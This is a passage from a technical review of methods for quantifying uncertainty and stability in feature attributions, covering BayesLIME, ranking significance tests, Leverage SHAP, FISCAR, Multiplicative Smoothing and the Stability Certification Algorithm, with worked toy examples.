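The 95% credible interval is centred on $\hat\phi_i$ and, with many masks, extends about $1.96\sqrt{V_{ii}\,s^2}$ to each side, where $s^2$ is essentially the weighted average squared error of the fit. Given the data and the prior, the score has a 95% probability of lying in this range. Slack and colleagues point out that $\hat\phi$ equals the scores LIME or KernelSHAP would return with the same weights, so the Bayesian version adds intervals without changing the scores.

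The error term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the linear model's output is from the network's. A network in normal use always returns the same output for the same input, so this mismatch looks like noise only because the masks are random. Suppose we fit "not bad film" with a constant term and give all masks equal weight. The scores are 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad", and the linear model misses the network's output by exactly 0.3 on every mask. With $N$ random masks, the standard error of each score is about $2 \times 0.3/\sqrt{N}$. A hundred masks give 0.4 ± 0.12 for "not" (two standard errors), the same as a hundred random orders. If the network were perfectly linear, there would be almost no error to estimate.

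This also makes it possible to predict the cost of a narrower interval. After $S$ initial masks, the estimated number of additional masks is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,\big(W_{\max}/z_\alpha\big)^2} - S$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and $W_{\max}$ is the desired distance from the centre of the interval to its end. To get from ±0.12 to ±0.05 in the example, we would need about 553 masks in total, or 453 more. Slack and colleagues tested the formula on images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 masks. The predicted widths were close to the observed ones, and the number of extra masks varied greatly between images. For the tightest intervals it ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a fixed number of masks for every input is wasteful for some and inadequate for others.

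BayesLIME and BayesSHAP can also choose which masks to run, a procedure called focused sampling. They generate a pool of candidate masks and estimate how uncertain the regression is about each one's output:

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat y(z)) = (z^\top V z + 1)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2}$$

Candidates with higher variance are more likely to be selected. The procedure runs the model on a batch of them, refits the regression, and repeats. Since $s^2$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends on which feature combinations the earlier masks covered poorly, rather than on where the linear model is most wrong.

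Focused sampling draws masks unevenly, which could bias the scores because the best linear fit to a non-linear model depends on which masks it includes. Slack and colleagues checked this on ImageNet pictures with VGG16, a convolutional network. Focused sampling needed 300 model calls to get within a distance of 0.1 of the scores from 10,000 random masks, while random sampling needed at least 450. After roughly 1,000 calls the remaining distance was about 0.06, so they found no sign of a serious bias.

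### How accurate the intervals are

95% intervals are calibrated if they contain the true score 95% of the time. Slack and colleagues calculated intervals from 100 perturbations (masked or otherwise altered copies of the input) and treated the score from 10,000 perturbations as the truth. BayesLIME's intervals contained that score in 91.4 to 97.2% of cases, depending on the dataset or image class, and BayesSHAP's in 87.9 to 98.4%. BayesSHAP's three lowest results were on COMPAS (criminal records), ImageNet pictures of broccoli, and German Credit (loan applications), where its intervals missed more than twice the expected 5% of the time.

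A strong prior can change BayesLIME's coverage. On the digit 4, coverage fell to 72.2% under a prior that assumed a tiny error and had the weight of 100 observations. Strong priors that assumed a large error raised coverage to 100%, which means the intervals were too wide.

Slack and colleagues also report that their Bayesian methods were 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP. They measured how much the scores moved when the input changed slightly, which tests robustness to input changes, not variation across repeated runs. The gain probably comes from the choice of masks, because the Bayesian methods used focused sampling in this comparison and their scores would otherwise match those of LIME and SHAP. BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on the German Credit dataset.

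In a smaller test, 31 people tried to recognise digits after the researchers had hidden the features each method selected as most important. They made errors on 30.7% of images with BayesLIME's selection hidden and 25.7% with LIME's. The researchers had picked BayesLIME's explanations by how well the linear model fitted, so the test is mostly evidence for that measure of fit and provides little evidence about the intervals.

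### Testing the ranking

People often look only at the top few features, so what they need is a guarantee about the ranking. In Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, the basic test asks whether the feature with the highest estimated score really has the highest score. The winner of a noisy comparison tends to have been lucky, and the test corrects for this by calculating its error probability only over cases in which that feature comes first. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test takes a simple form. It confirms feature $i$ over feature $j$ if

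$$\frac{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2 + \mathrm{SE}_j^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the right side is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%.

One procedure applies the test to first place, then second, and so on until the test fails. The ranks confirmed by then are all correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Another procedure checks whether a fixed number of top features are the right ones, regardless of order.

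Goldwasser and Hooker ran both procedures on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. They treated the most common ranking as correct. The error rate never exceeded the permitted level. But on German Credit, with $\alpha$ at 5%, the procedure failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. More samples would resolve some of these cases, although no number of samples can rank two features whose Shapley values are equal.

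The guarantee assumes that the estimated scores are independent and normal, with known variances. Independence holds if every feature has its own random sample. It fails when features share the same orders, as in the example of "not" and "bad", where the formula would use a standard deviation of 0.85 for the difference instead of 1.2. If two features had equal true scores and errors this strongly correlated, a test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference about 17% of the time. The problem is usually smaller with many features. Since the scores have a fixed sum, the average correlation between 20 equally variable scores is only about −0.05. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge that KernelSHAP's scores may be mildly correlated, but found that their tests still stayed within the permitted error rate.

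Stopping as soon as a test succeeds creates a different problem. Each additional check is another chance of a false positive, so the overall error rate rises above $\alpha$. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which remains valid no matter how often the user checks it. StableSHAP discards the samples for two features it cannot separate and draws new ones, with a sample size of

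$$n' = z_{1-\alpha/2}^2\,\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j)^2}$$

for each feature, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a single contribution of feature $i$. For "not" and "bad", this gives 18 samples each. Halving the gap between the scores would quadruple the number.

StableSHAP uses most of its model calls on close comparisons. For one person in a census dataset, the initial 100 samples were enough for marital status, which ranked first by a wide margin, while occupation needed many more. SPRT-SHAP was more conservative and made fewer errors, but in nine of ten settings it failed to confirm the order of the top five features on every input.

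Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, take a more descriptive approach. They run a method 50 times on the same input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score and measure how much the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features overlap:

$$D(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance between two features' score distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Conti and colleagues find the largest $k$ for which every pair among the top $k$ features is at least a chosen distance apart. They call this k-stability, though it doesn't measure whether the model's prediction stays the same. On four tabular datasets, they found SHAP generally more consistent than LIME. On two of them, SHAP returned practically identical scores in every run.

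Unlike a significance test, k-stability has no stated error rate. It measures how reliable the ranking from a single run is, so extra repetitions make the measurement more precise but don't make the ranking more reliable. Averaging the 50 runs would give a more accurate ranking than any single run, but k-stability does not measure the reliability of that average.

### Smaller errors from the same number of calls

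A better choice of masks can also reduce the error. KernelSHAP usually samples masks in proportion to their regression weights, which favours nearly empty and nearly full ones. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace these probabilities with leverage scores. In a regression, the leverage score of a row measures how strongly that row can influence the fit. Computing it for all $2^d$ masks would normally be impossible, but Musco and Witter prove that for a mask showing $k$ of $d$ features it is simply

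$$\ell_k = \binom{d}{k}^{-1}$$

There are $\binom{d}{k}$ masks of size $k$, so every size is equally likely overall. The algorithm, Leverage SHAP, can pick a size from 1 to $d-1$ at random and then a random mask of that size. With 15 features, masks that show either one feature or all but one make up 14% of the sample on average, compared with 33% under KernelSHAP's probabilities.

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, about $d\log(d/\delta) + d/(\epsilon\delta)$ model calls, up to an unspecified constant, are enough for

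$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|_2^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the chosen tolerance, and $\gamma$ measures how poorly a linear function of the mask fits the model's outputs. If the fit is exact, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound allows no error. For "not bad film", $\gamma$ is 6.75, so even with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound allows a combined error of 0.33 across the three scores, the largest of which is only 0.4.

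A user also cannot calculate $\gamma$ without running all the masks. The bound is therefore a reason to prefer the sampling scheme, but not an error bar for a particular explanation. It also limits the total error rather than the error in each score, so a feature with a small score could still have the wrong sign.

Musco and Witter measured the practical benefit on tree models, for which a special algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. The table shows the average squared error relative to the squared size of the attribution, with ten model calls per feature. "Optimised KernelSHAP", the version in the widely used SHAP library, pairs masks and avoids repeats.

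| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0592 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

On Communities, Leverage SHAP's squared error was 0.0139, so its error was about 12% of the size of the attribution. Across eight datasets, its squared error was roughly half that of the optimised version. Pairing made an even bigger difference, since Leverage SHAP's error was around four or more times as large without it.

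Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, reduce the error further by using a simpler model $g$ to predict the outputs on masked inputs. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$$

The model $g$ is of a type, such as a set of decision trees, for which the first term is quick to compute exactly. Only the second term requires sampling, and its sampling error is small if $g$ predicts the outputs well. If $g$ captured the interaction between "not" and "bad" perfectly, no sampling error would remain.

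Training $g$ and estimating the correction on the same masks would bias the result, because $g$ fits the masks it was trained on better than others. Witter and colleagues therefore split the masks into groups and correct each version of $g$ only on masks left out of its training. The estimates are then right on average, even if $g$ is inaccurate. With trees as $g$, the average error was up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But the trees need enough examples to learn from, and with few model calls this version did worse than KernelSHAP.

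Even with these improvements, an estimated score still needs a reported error. One simple way to calculate it is to split the available calls among ten independent estimates and average them. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by $\sqrt{10}$.

### A single interval for the whole explanation

Tang and colleagues object that separate intervals for each feature are hard to use when there are many features, and don't show whether a high score for one tends to coincide with a low score for another. Their method, FISCAR, summarises an explanation in one number. It ranks the features by the size of their scores, reveals them from the top down and adds up the squared distances from the full prediction:

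$$V = \sum_{m=1}^{d}\big[f(x) - v(\text{top } m \text{ features})\big]^2$$

A low $V$ means the output approaches the full prediction quickly. If the ranking is "not", "bad", "film", the outputs are −0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so $V$ is 0.36. If sampling error puts "bad" first, the outputs are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and $V$ is 1.0.

FISCAR repeats the explanation, collects the values of $V$ and fits an inverse-gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers. It reports the narrowest range that contains 95% of the fitted distribution. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is an approximation. It would fit the example poorly, because with a fixed reference input nearly all runs would give a $V$ of either 0.36 or 1.0. $V$ also stays the same if the scores change without affecting the ranking. A run that scores "not" at 0.3 and one that scores it at 0.5 have the same $V$ as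 long as both rank "not" first and "bad" second.

Tang and colleagues tested FISCAR on three small tabular datasets by making the explanations more or less random. For LIME they used 10% or 100% of the background data, and for SHAP they sampled 20% or 80% of the feature subsets. With 100 runs per input, the intervals were wider in the more random setting on every dataset. This shows that the measure responds to randomness, but not that a 95% interval has 95% coverage. FISCAR also takes much more compute than BayesLIME because it needs repeated runs, while BayesLIME needs only one.

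A second use is to detect models built to fool explanation methods. Such a model makes biased decisions on real inputs but detects the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create and makes unbiased decisions on those. Tang and colleagues found that $V$ varied more for these models. A threshold on its variance over 20 runs caught 96.9% of cases with LIME and 97.6% with SHAP on COMPAS, and 100% with LIME and 83.9% with SHAP on German Credit. These figures are hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, since a threshold that flagged every model would catch 100%.

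### What the interval covers

A sampling interval describes the error in estimating a particular score. With a million random orders, "bad" would have a Shapley value of 0 ± 0.001. Finding out what happens when "bad" is missing from the review would still require leave-one-out, which gives 0.6. With enough samples, LIME's score for "not" would have a narrow interval around 0.4 with equal weights and around 0.6 with halved weights. The two intervals wouldn't overlap, but each would be correct for its own setting.

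The coverage tests have the same limit. Slack and colleagues used scores from the same method, run with more perturbations, as the ground truth, so their results show how well a short run predicts a long one. If masking distorts the model's outputs, both runs contain the distortion. Slack and colleagues also warn that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable to models that behave differently on artificial inputs. For such a model, the interval could be narrow even though the score is completely misleading.

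The interval also depends on which parts of the calculation the user repeats. It includes the variation from choosing different background examples only if each run draws new background data. Networks trained to produce attributions directly may give identical scores every time, so their prediction errors don't show up as variation between runs. None of these intervals covers variation between training runs of the explained model.

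*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) derives intervals for a feature's average importance across a population. These intervals account for having only a limited number of examples from that population. Such an interval can be narrow even when the feature's score varies widely from person to person, so it cannot serve as an error bar for the explanation of a single prediction.

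## Does the prediction hold when more features are shown?

Even an attribution with no sampling error does not show whether the top-ranked features are enough for the prediction. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), a vision transformer classified a photograph as a goldfish with a probability of 98.7%. With only the top quarter of the patches, as ranked by SHAP, the probability was still 95.9%. Adding one more patch of the photograph lowered it to 30.2% and made "axolotl", a kind of salamander, the top prediction at 55.1%.

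### Consistency, stability and the stability rate

A selection of features is consistent if the model predicts the same class from those features alone as from the full input. It is stable if the prediction also stays the same whichever other features we add. The goldfish selection is consistent but not stable.

With $d$ features, of which $k$ are selected, there are $2^{d-k}$ possible additions. For an image of 196 patches with 49 selected, that is more than $10^{44}$, so nobody can check them all. Xue and colleagues therefore define two limited versions:

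- Incremental stability with radius $r$ means that adding up to $r$ features to the selection never changes the prediction.
- Decremental stability with radius $r$ means that removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full input never produces a different class from the one the selection gives.

Unlike incremental stability, decremental stability implies consistency, because removing nothing leaves the full input. If both hold with a radius of at least half the number of unselected features, the selection is fully stable, because adding any of those features gives an input within that radius of either the selection or the full input.

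A yes-or-no answer hides a lot. One selection may fail because of a single unusual patch and another because almost any patch changes the class. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, therefore measure how often the prediction survives. If $A$ is a set of added features, drawn so that every set of up to $r$ unselected features is equally likely, the stability rate of a selection $S$ is

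$$\tau_r(S) = P\big(\text{class of } S \cup A = \text{class of } S\big)$$

A rate of 1 means incremental stability, which Jin and colleagues call hard stability. They call the version based on the rate soft stability.

In "not bad film", the selection {not} gives −0.2, which means a negative review. At radius 1, we can add nothing, "film" or "bad". Only adding "bad" changes the class, so the prediction holds in two of the three cases, a rate of 2/3. The table shows the other selections that contain "not" or "bad".

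| Selection | Output | Consistent? | Rate at radius 1 | Rate at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {not} | −0.2 | no | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| {bad} | −0.6 | no | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| {not, film} | −0.2 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {bad, film} | −0.6 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {not, bad} | 0.4 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| {not, bad, film} | 0.4 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The rate compares each new prediction with the prediction from the selection, not with the prediction for the full input. {not} therefore has a rate of two out of three because the prediction stays negative in two of the three cases, even though the full review is positive. A high rate is useful only if the selection is consistent, which takes two model calls to check.

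Including "film" in the selection also lowers the rate from 2/3 to 1/2, although that word doesn't affect the model's output, because it leaves one fewer harmless addition to count. Rates are therefore easiest to compare between selections of the same size.

Other researchers use "stability" differently. Conti and colleagues list definitions that require similar inputs to have similar explanations. These definitions concern changes to the input rather than to the selection.

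### Multiplicative Smoothing

Since checking every addition is impossible, Xue and colleagues replace the model with one whose output can change only slowly as features appear. Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and masks it otherwise. It then averages the model's class probabilities over these random masks:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x \odot z)\big], \qquad P(z_i = 1) = \lambda$$

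The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature is multiplied by its entry in the mask $z$, so a masked feature becomes zero. The model is unchanged at $\lambda = 1$, and a smaller $\lambda$ smooths it more. To make a prediction from a selection, the method masks the unselected features and then masks some of the selected ones at random.

The averaging limits the effect of any added feature. In a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the random masks, the new feature stays hidden, so the output doesn't change. In the remaining fraction $\lambda$, a class probability can change by at most 1, because it lies between 0 and 1. The average therefore changes by at most $\lambda$, and adding $r$ features changes it by at most $r\lambda$. This property is called Lipschitz continuity.

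In the worst case, the top class loses $r\lambda$ while the runner-up gains $r\lambda$. The top class cannot fall behind as long as $2r\lambda$ is no larger than the gap between them, so the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities for the selection. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full input, gives the radius of decremental stability.

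Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, the top class has probability 0.75, and the runner-up has probability 0.15. The gap is 0.6, so the formula gives 1.2, which certifies one added feature. After one addition, the top class still has at least 0.50 and the runner-up has at most 0.40. After two additions, the bound allows the top class to fall to 0.25 and the runner-up to rise to 0.65, so the order could reverse.

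Smoothing methods that protect against small changes in pixel values usually add noise, such as Gaussian noise. Adding noise to the mask would not work, because the zero that hides a feature would become another number and partly reveal the feature.

An exact average over independent masks would require $2^d$ model calls. Xue and colleagues avoid this with masks that depend on one another. For example, each feature can be placed at random at one of 64 evenly spaced positions on a circle. A mask keeps the features that fall within an arc covering a quarter of the circle. Rotating the arc through all 64 positions produces 64 masks, and every feature is visible in exactly 16 of them. The bound requires only this property, so 64 model calls give the smoothed prediction exactly and the certificate has no failure probability. Xue and colleagues found that even 16 masks worked well. They acknowledge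 that the features could be arranged unluckily, but did not encounter such a case.

### The price of the certificate

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, which may not agree with the original. In the toy example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the random mask leaves both "not" and "bad" visible a quarter of the time, only "not" a quarter of the time, only "bad" a quarter of the time, and neither for the rest. The smoothed output for {not, bad} is

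$$\tfrac14(0.4) + \tfrac14(-0.2) + \tfrac14(-0.6) + \tfrac14(0) = -0.1$$

so the positive review has become negative. "Film" still has no effect, so the full sentence also gives −0.1. The selection {not} gives −0.1 too, which makes it consistent and fully stable. Smoothing has turned a misleading explanation into a perfectly stable one by changing the prediction it was supposed to explain.

The review stays positive only if $\lambda$ is above 2/3, but certifying even one added feature requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1/2. This is because the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, certifying one feature requires a gap of 1, which means complete certainty. With $\lambda = 0.25$, one feature requires a gap of 0.5 and two features require a gap of 1.

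An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* measures how such strong smoothing affects accuracy. It tests a vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and RoBERTa on tweets that express one of four emotions, using 64 random masks per prediction.

| | No smoothing | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 89.3% | 80.9% | 66.3% |
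| RoBERTa, accuracy | 83.4% | 72.7% | 39.8% |
| Largest radius MuS can certify | none | 1 | 2 |

Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. One likely reason for the difference is that they first fine-tuned each network for five epochs on randomly masked inputs. The network they certified therefore differs from the original in its weights as well as in the averaging. Fine-tuning makes sense because if we select 16 of 64 patches and $\lambda$ is 0.25, only four patches are visible on average. Even with fine-tuning, ResNet50 lost much more accuracy than the vision transformer.

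Users get only a modest guarantee in return. The researchers report on their blog, DebugML, that with $\lambda = 1/8$, about 20% of 2,000 ImageNet photographs had a consistent selection with a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. In the paper's set-up, each image has 64 patches, so one patch makes up 1.6% of it. A radius of 1% is therefore less than one patch, and doesn't guarantee that the prediction will hold when we add one.

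The true radii are probably larger than the certified ones. Xue and colleagues also ran an automated search on 250 inputs for changes to the selection that would alter the prediction. The prediction often stayed the same under changes covering up to half of the input. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, but the wide gap between these results and the certified radii suggests that the certificate is conservative. Its bound assumes that each added feature, whenever visible, moves the top class from 1 to 0 and the runner-up from 0 to 1.

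### The Stability Certification Algorithm

Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate of the original model instead, without smoothing it. Their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) works as follows:

1. Run the model on the selected features alone and note the predicted class.
2. Draw a random addition of up to $r$ features, with every possible addition equally likely. In practice, this means first drawing the number of features $k$, with a probability proportional to the number of additions of that size, and then choosing $k$ hidden features at random.
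3. Run the model on the enlarged selection and check whether the class is still the same.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $N$ times, and report the share of cases in which the class stayed the same.

This share, $\hat\tau_r$, is an average of independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an average can be from its true value:

$$P\big(|\hat\tau_r - \tau_r| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

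To keep the probability of a larger error below $\delta$, we need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, this is 150. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model, the number of features or the radius. For an image with 196 patches, SCA is cheaper than leave-one-out, which takes 197 model calls. Greater precision is expensive, though, and an error of at most 0.01 would take about 15,000 samples.

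In one example from the earlier draft, SHAP selects patches from a photograph of a cardoon. The network still predicted "cardoon" in 96.7% of 150 samples with up to four patches added, so the true rate is at least 86.7%, with 90% confidence. The estimate can also separate explanations that look alike. DebugML shows LIME and SHAP selections for the same image that overlap heavily but have stability rates of 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP at radius 2.

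The confidence level applies to one radius at a time. To draw a curve over 100 radii and be 90% confident in all of it, we could divide $\delta$ by 100, which raises the requirement to 381 samples per radius.

### What the "hard" certificate allows

SCA also has a version for hard stability. It requires every sample to keep the same class, and needs only

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

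samples, or 22 with both parameters at 0.1. If more than 10% of the possible additions changed the prediction, the chance of 22 agreements in a row would be below $0.9^{22}$, which is just under 0.1.

Despite its name, this version does not establish hard stability, because it bounds the share of additions that change the prediction but cannot rule out that some do. Suppose 49 of 196 patches are selected and exactly one of the 147 hidden patches would change the class on its own. At radius 1 there are 148 cases, including the one where we add nothing. All 22 samples would miss the harmful patch 86% of the time. Even 150 samples, the number Jin and colleagues used for both versions in their experiments, would miss it 36% of the time.

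At radius 1, testing every case is better than sampling. Running the model once on the selection alone and once with each of the 147 hidden patches added takes 148 calls, fewer than SCA's 150. This gives the exact rate and identifies every patch that changes the prediction. Sampling becomes worthwhile at radius 2, where there are 10,879 cases.

A larger radius doesn't make the test stricter for a single harmful patch. Suppose adding the patch always changes the class, whatever else we add. At radius 10, about 7% of all additions contain the patch, so the stability rate is about 0.93, which is within the 10% of violations that the certificate tolerates. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough for some high-stakes uses, where an adversary might look for the additions that change the class.

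Drawing all additions with equal probability also gives most of the weight to large ones, because there are many more of them. With 147 hidden patches and a radius of 10, about 93% of the samples add exactly ten patches. A selection could fail after many small additions and still have a high rate at radius 10. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that computes a separate rate for each exact number of added features and reports the lowest.

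### Why mild smoothing can help

SCA works on any model, including a smoothed one. As it doesn't need $\lambda$ to be below 1/2, Jin and colleagues could test milder smoothing. They explain its effect by writing the model's output as a sum of separate effects and interactions:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} c_T$$

Each coefficient $c_T$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in $T$ are visible. In the toy example, the coefficients are −0.2 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and 1.2 for the pair. Smoothing keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$, so all $k$ features of an interaction survive together with probability $\lambda^k$. The smoothed output is therefore

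$$\tilde v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \lambda^{|T|}\, c_T$$

At $\lambda = 0.8$, the effect of a single feature keeps 80% of its size, an interaction between two features keeps 64%, and an interaction among ten features keeps about 11%. Mild smoothing therefore preserves most of the simple effects and removes most of the complicated interactions. Those interactions can make a prediction change abruptly when one more feature completes a combination.

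From this, Jin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the stability rate. If $\gamma$ is how far the output can move before the class changes, and $Q$ is the average total size of the effects and interactions that an addition brings in, then

$$\tau_r(v) \ge 1 - \frac{Q}{\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau_r(\tilde v) \ge 1 - \frac{\lambda Q}{\gamma}$$

The proof in the May 2025 version leaves interactions between selected and added features out of $Q$. In the toy example, its formula implies that adding "bad" to "not" lowers the output by 0.6, but it raises the output by 0.6. Adding the missing interactions to $Q$ corrects the error, and the bound then holds because they also shrink by at least a factor of $\lambda$.

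The bound still provides little evidence that smoothing helps in a given case. For {not} at radius 1, $Q$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, so the lower bound on the stability rate is −2 for the original model and −1.4 with $\lambda = 0.8$. Neither bound is informative, because a rate can't be negative. The theorem also keeps $\gamma$ fixed, although smoothing usually moves the output closer to the point where the class changes. If a model has no interactions and an output of zero for the empty input, smoothing multiplies all its outputs by $\lambda$, so no prediction or stability rate changes.

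The case for mild smoothing therefore depends on experiments. Jin and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens. They selected a random quarter of the features and used 32 masks for each smoothed prediction. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 upwards generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ResNet18. RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. The improvement was greatest at small radii and, according to the earlier draft, did not always grow with stronger smoothing.

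Because the selections were random, these results don't show how much smoothing helps the selections people would use in practice. Smoothing also increases the number of model calls per SCA estimate from 150 to 4,800. A higher rate isn't always an improvement. In the toy example, $\lambda = 0.8$ changes no predictions, while $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the rate of {not} from 2/3 to 1 only by changing the prediction for the whole review to negative.

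### Attribution methods compared with random selection

Jin and colleagues used SCA to compare LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MFABA, a newer gradient-based method, with a random ranking. They selected the top 25% of features for each input. The images were 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, each divided into 196 patches. The texts were 10,653 items from TweetEval, a collection of tweet classification tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech, and each token was a feature.

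On the image models, all four attribution methods had higher stability rates than random selection, and LIME and SHAP had the highest. LIME and SHAP may have an advantage in this test because they compute their scores from the model's outputs on masked inputs, and the stability rate uses masked inputs too. On RoBERTa, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

The comparison with random selection matters because a high rate can come from the model rather than the explanation. A model that always predicts the same class gives every selection a rate of 1. Rates can also be high when a network predicts one class for heavily masked inputs, as ResNet-50 did with "crossword puzzle" in experiments by Jain and colleagues. This may be one reason for the small differences on RoBERTa. Reporting how many of the selections were consistent would help rule it out.

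Jin and colleagues did not include leave-one-out or the plain gradient. Xue and colleagues tested the plain gradient on their smoothed models and found that it tended to need more features than SHAP for a consistent and stable selection. But many of the results were close, and Xue and colleagues did not consider the ranking of the methods decisive.

Jin and colleagues also report that SCA certifies more than MuS. MuS's guarantees end at a radius of $1/(2\lambda)$, while SCA still gives useful rates with 100 added patches. However, MuS guarantees that no addition within its radius changes the smoothed model's prediction, whereas a stability rate of 0.9 allows one addition in ten to change the original model's prediction. On RoBERTa, MuS was sometimes competitive at small radii, but only with $\lambda = 0.125$, which hides seven of every eight tokens.

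Both methods depend on how we hide features. If the axolotl prediction appears only because the network has never been trained on images with most patches missing, the instability comes from the masking as much as from the selection. Of the two corrections for masked inputs, MCal could change the stability rates, but ReCalX does not. Jin and colleagues tested only square patches and a fixed 25% selection, and acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the masking and the cut-off.

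### Selecting every feature

The whole input is always a perfectly stable selection, and in the earlier draft, larger selections generally had higher stability rates. Anyone could therefore raise the rate by selecting more features.

Xue and colleagues reply that a good explanation must also be concise. They propose adding features in the order of their attribution scores and stopping as soon as the selection is consistent and stable with the desired radii. The fewer features this takes, the better the attribution. For "not bad film" with a radius of 1, a ranking that starts with "not" and "bad", in either order, needs two words, while one that puts "film" first or second needs all three. Exact Shapley values give 0 to both "bad" and "film", so the result depends on how we break the tie.

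Jin and colleagues control for size more simply, by using 25% of the image for every method. This makes the comparison fair, but a quarter may be too much for some photographs and too little for others.

Neither approach finds the smallest stable selection. Adding features in order of their scores can include unnecessary ones, and Xue and colleagues guarantee stability but not conciseness. Proofs that a set of features is sufficient can directly address whether the set is minimal, and can also allow hidden features to take values other than the reference value.

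Even the smallest stable selection may be one of several. If a photograph contains two goldfish, the patches showing either fish might be enough to determine the prediction. A selection showing only the left fish would then be concise, consistent and stable, although the model might respond just as strongly to the right one.

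## Does the explanation hold when the input changes slightly?

A change too small to notice can completely alter an image's attribution. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an image that VGG16 classified as an abacus. After an attack on the image, the network still predicted "abacus", but the attribution was unrelated to an abacus.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) credits Ghorbani and colleagues with first showing, in 2019, that an automated search can find small input changes that alter the attribution but not the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues then extended the attack to make the attribution match a pattern chosen in advance. An attacker could therefore hide what a model relies on from people who use attributions to check it, without affecting its predictions.

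### Why gradients are easy to change

A small function shows how this can happen:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

The second feature, $x_2$, can never move the output by more than 0.02. At the input $(1, 0)$, the output is 1 and the gradient is 1 for both features. When $x_2$ moves from 0 to about 0.031, the output is again exactly 1, but the gradient for $x_2$ is −1. The gradient changes sign because it measures the slope of tiny, steep ripples in the output, not their height.

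When the input to a smooth model changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ and the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves. To change the gradient while barely changing the output, an attacker looks for a direction at right angles to the gradient in which the function curves strongly. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so there are many directions to try. ReLU networks consist of flat pieces instead of smooth curves, so their gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges.

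*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes one such search. It starts from a small random change and takes 100 steps, each in a direction that makes the new attribution less similar to the old one, with a penalty if the predicted class changes. It repeats this from three starting points. For ReLU networks, the search uses a smoothed version of ReLU, because ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but the results come from the original network.

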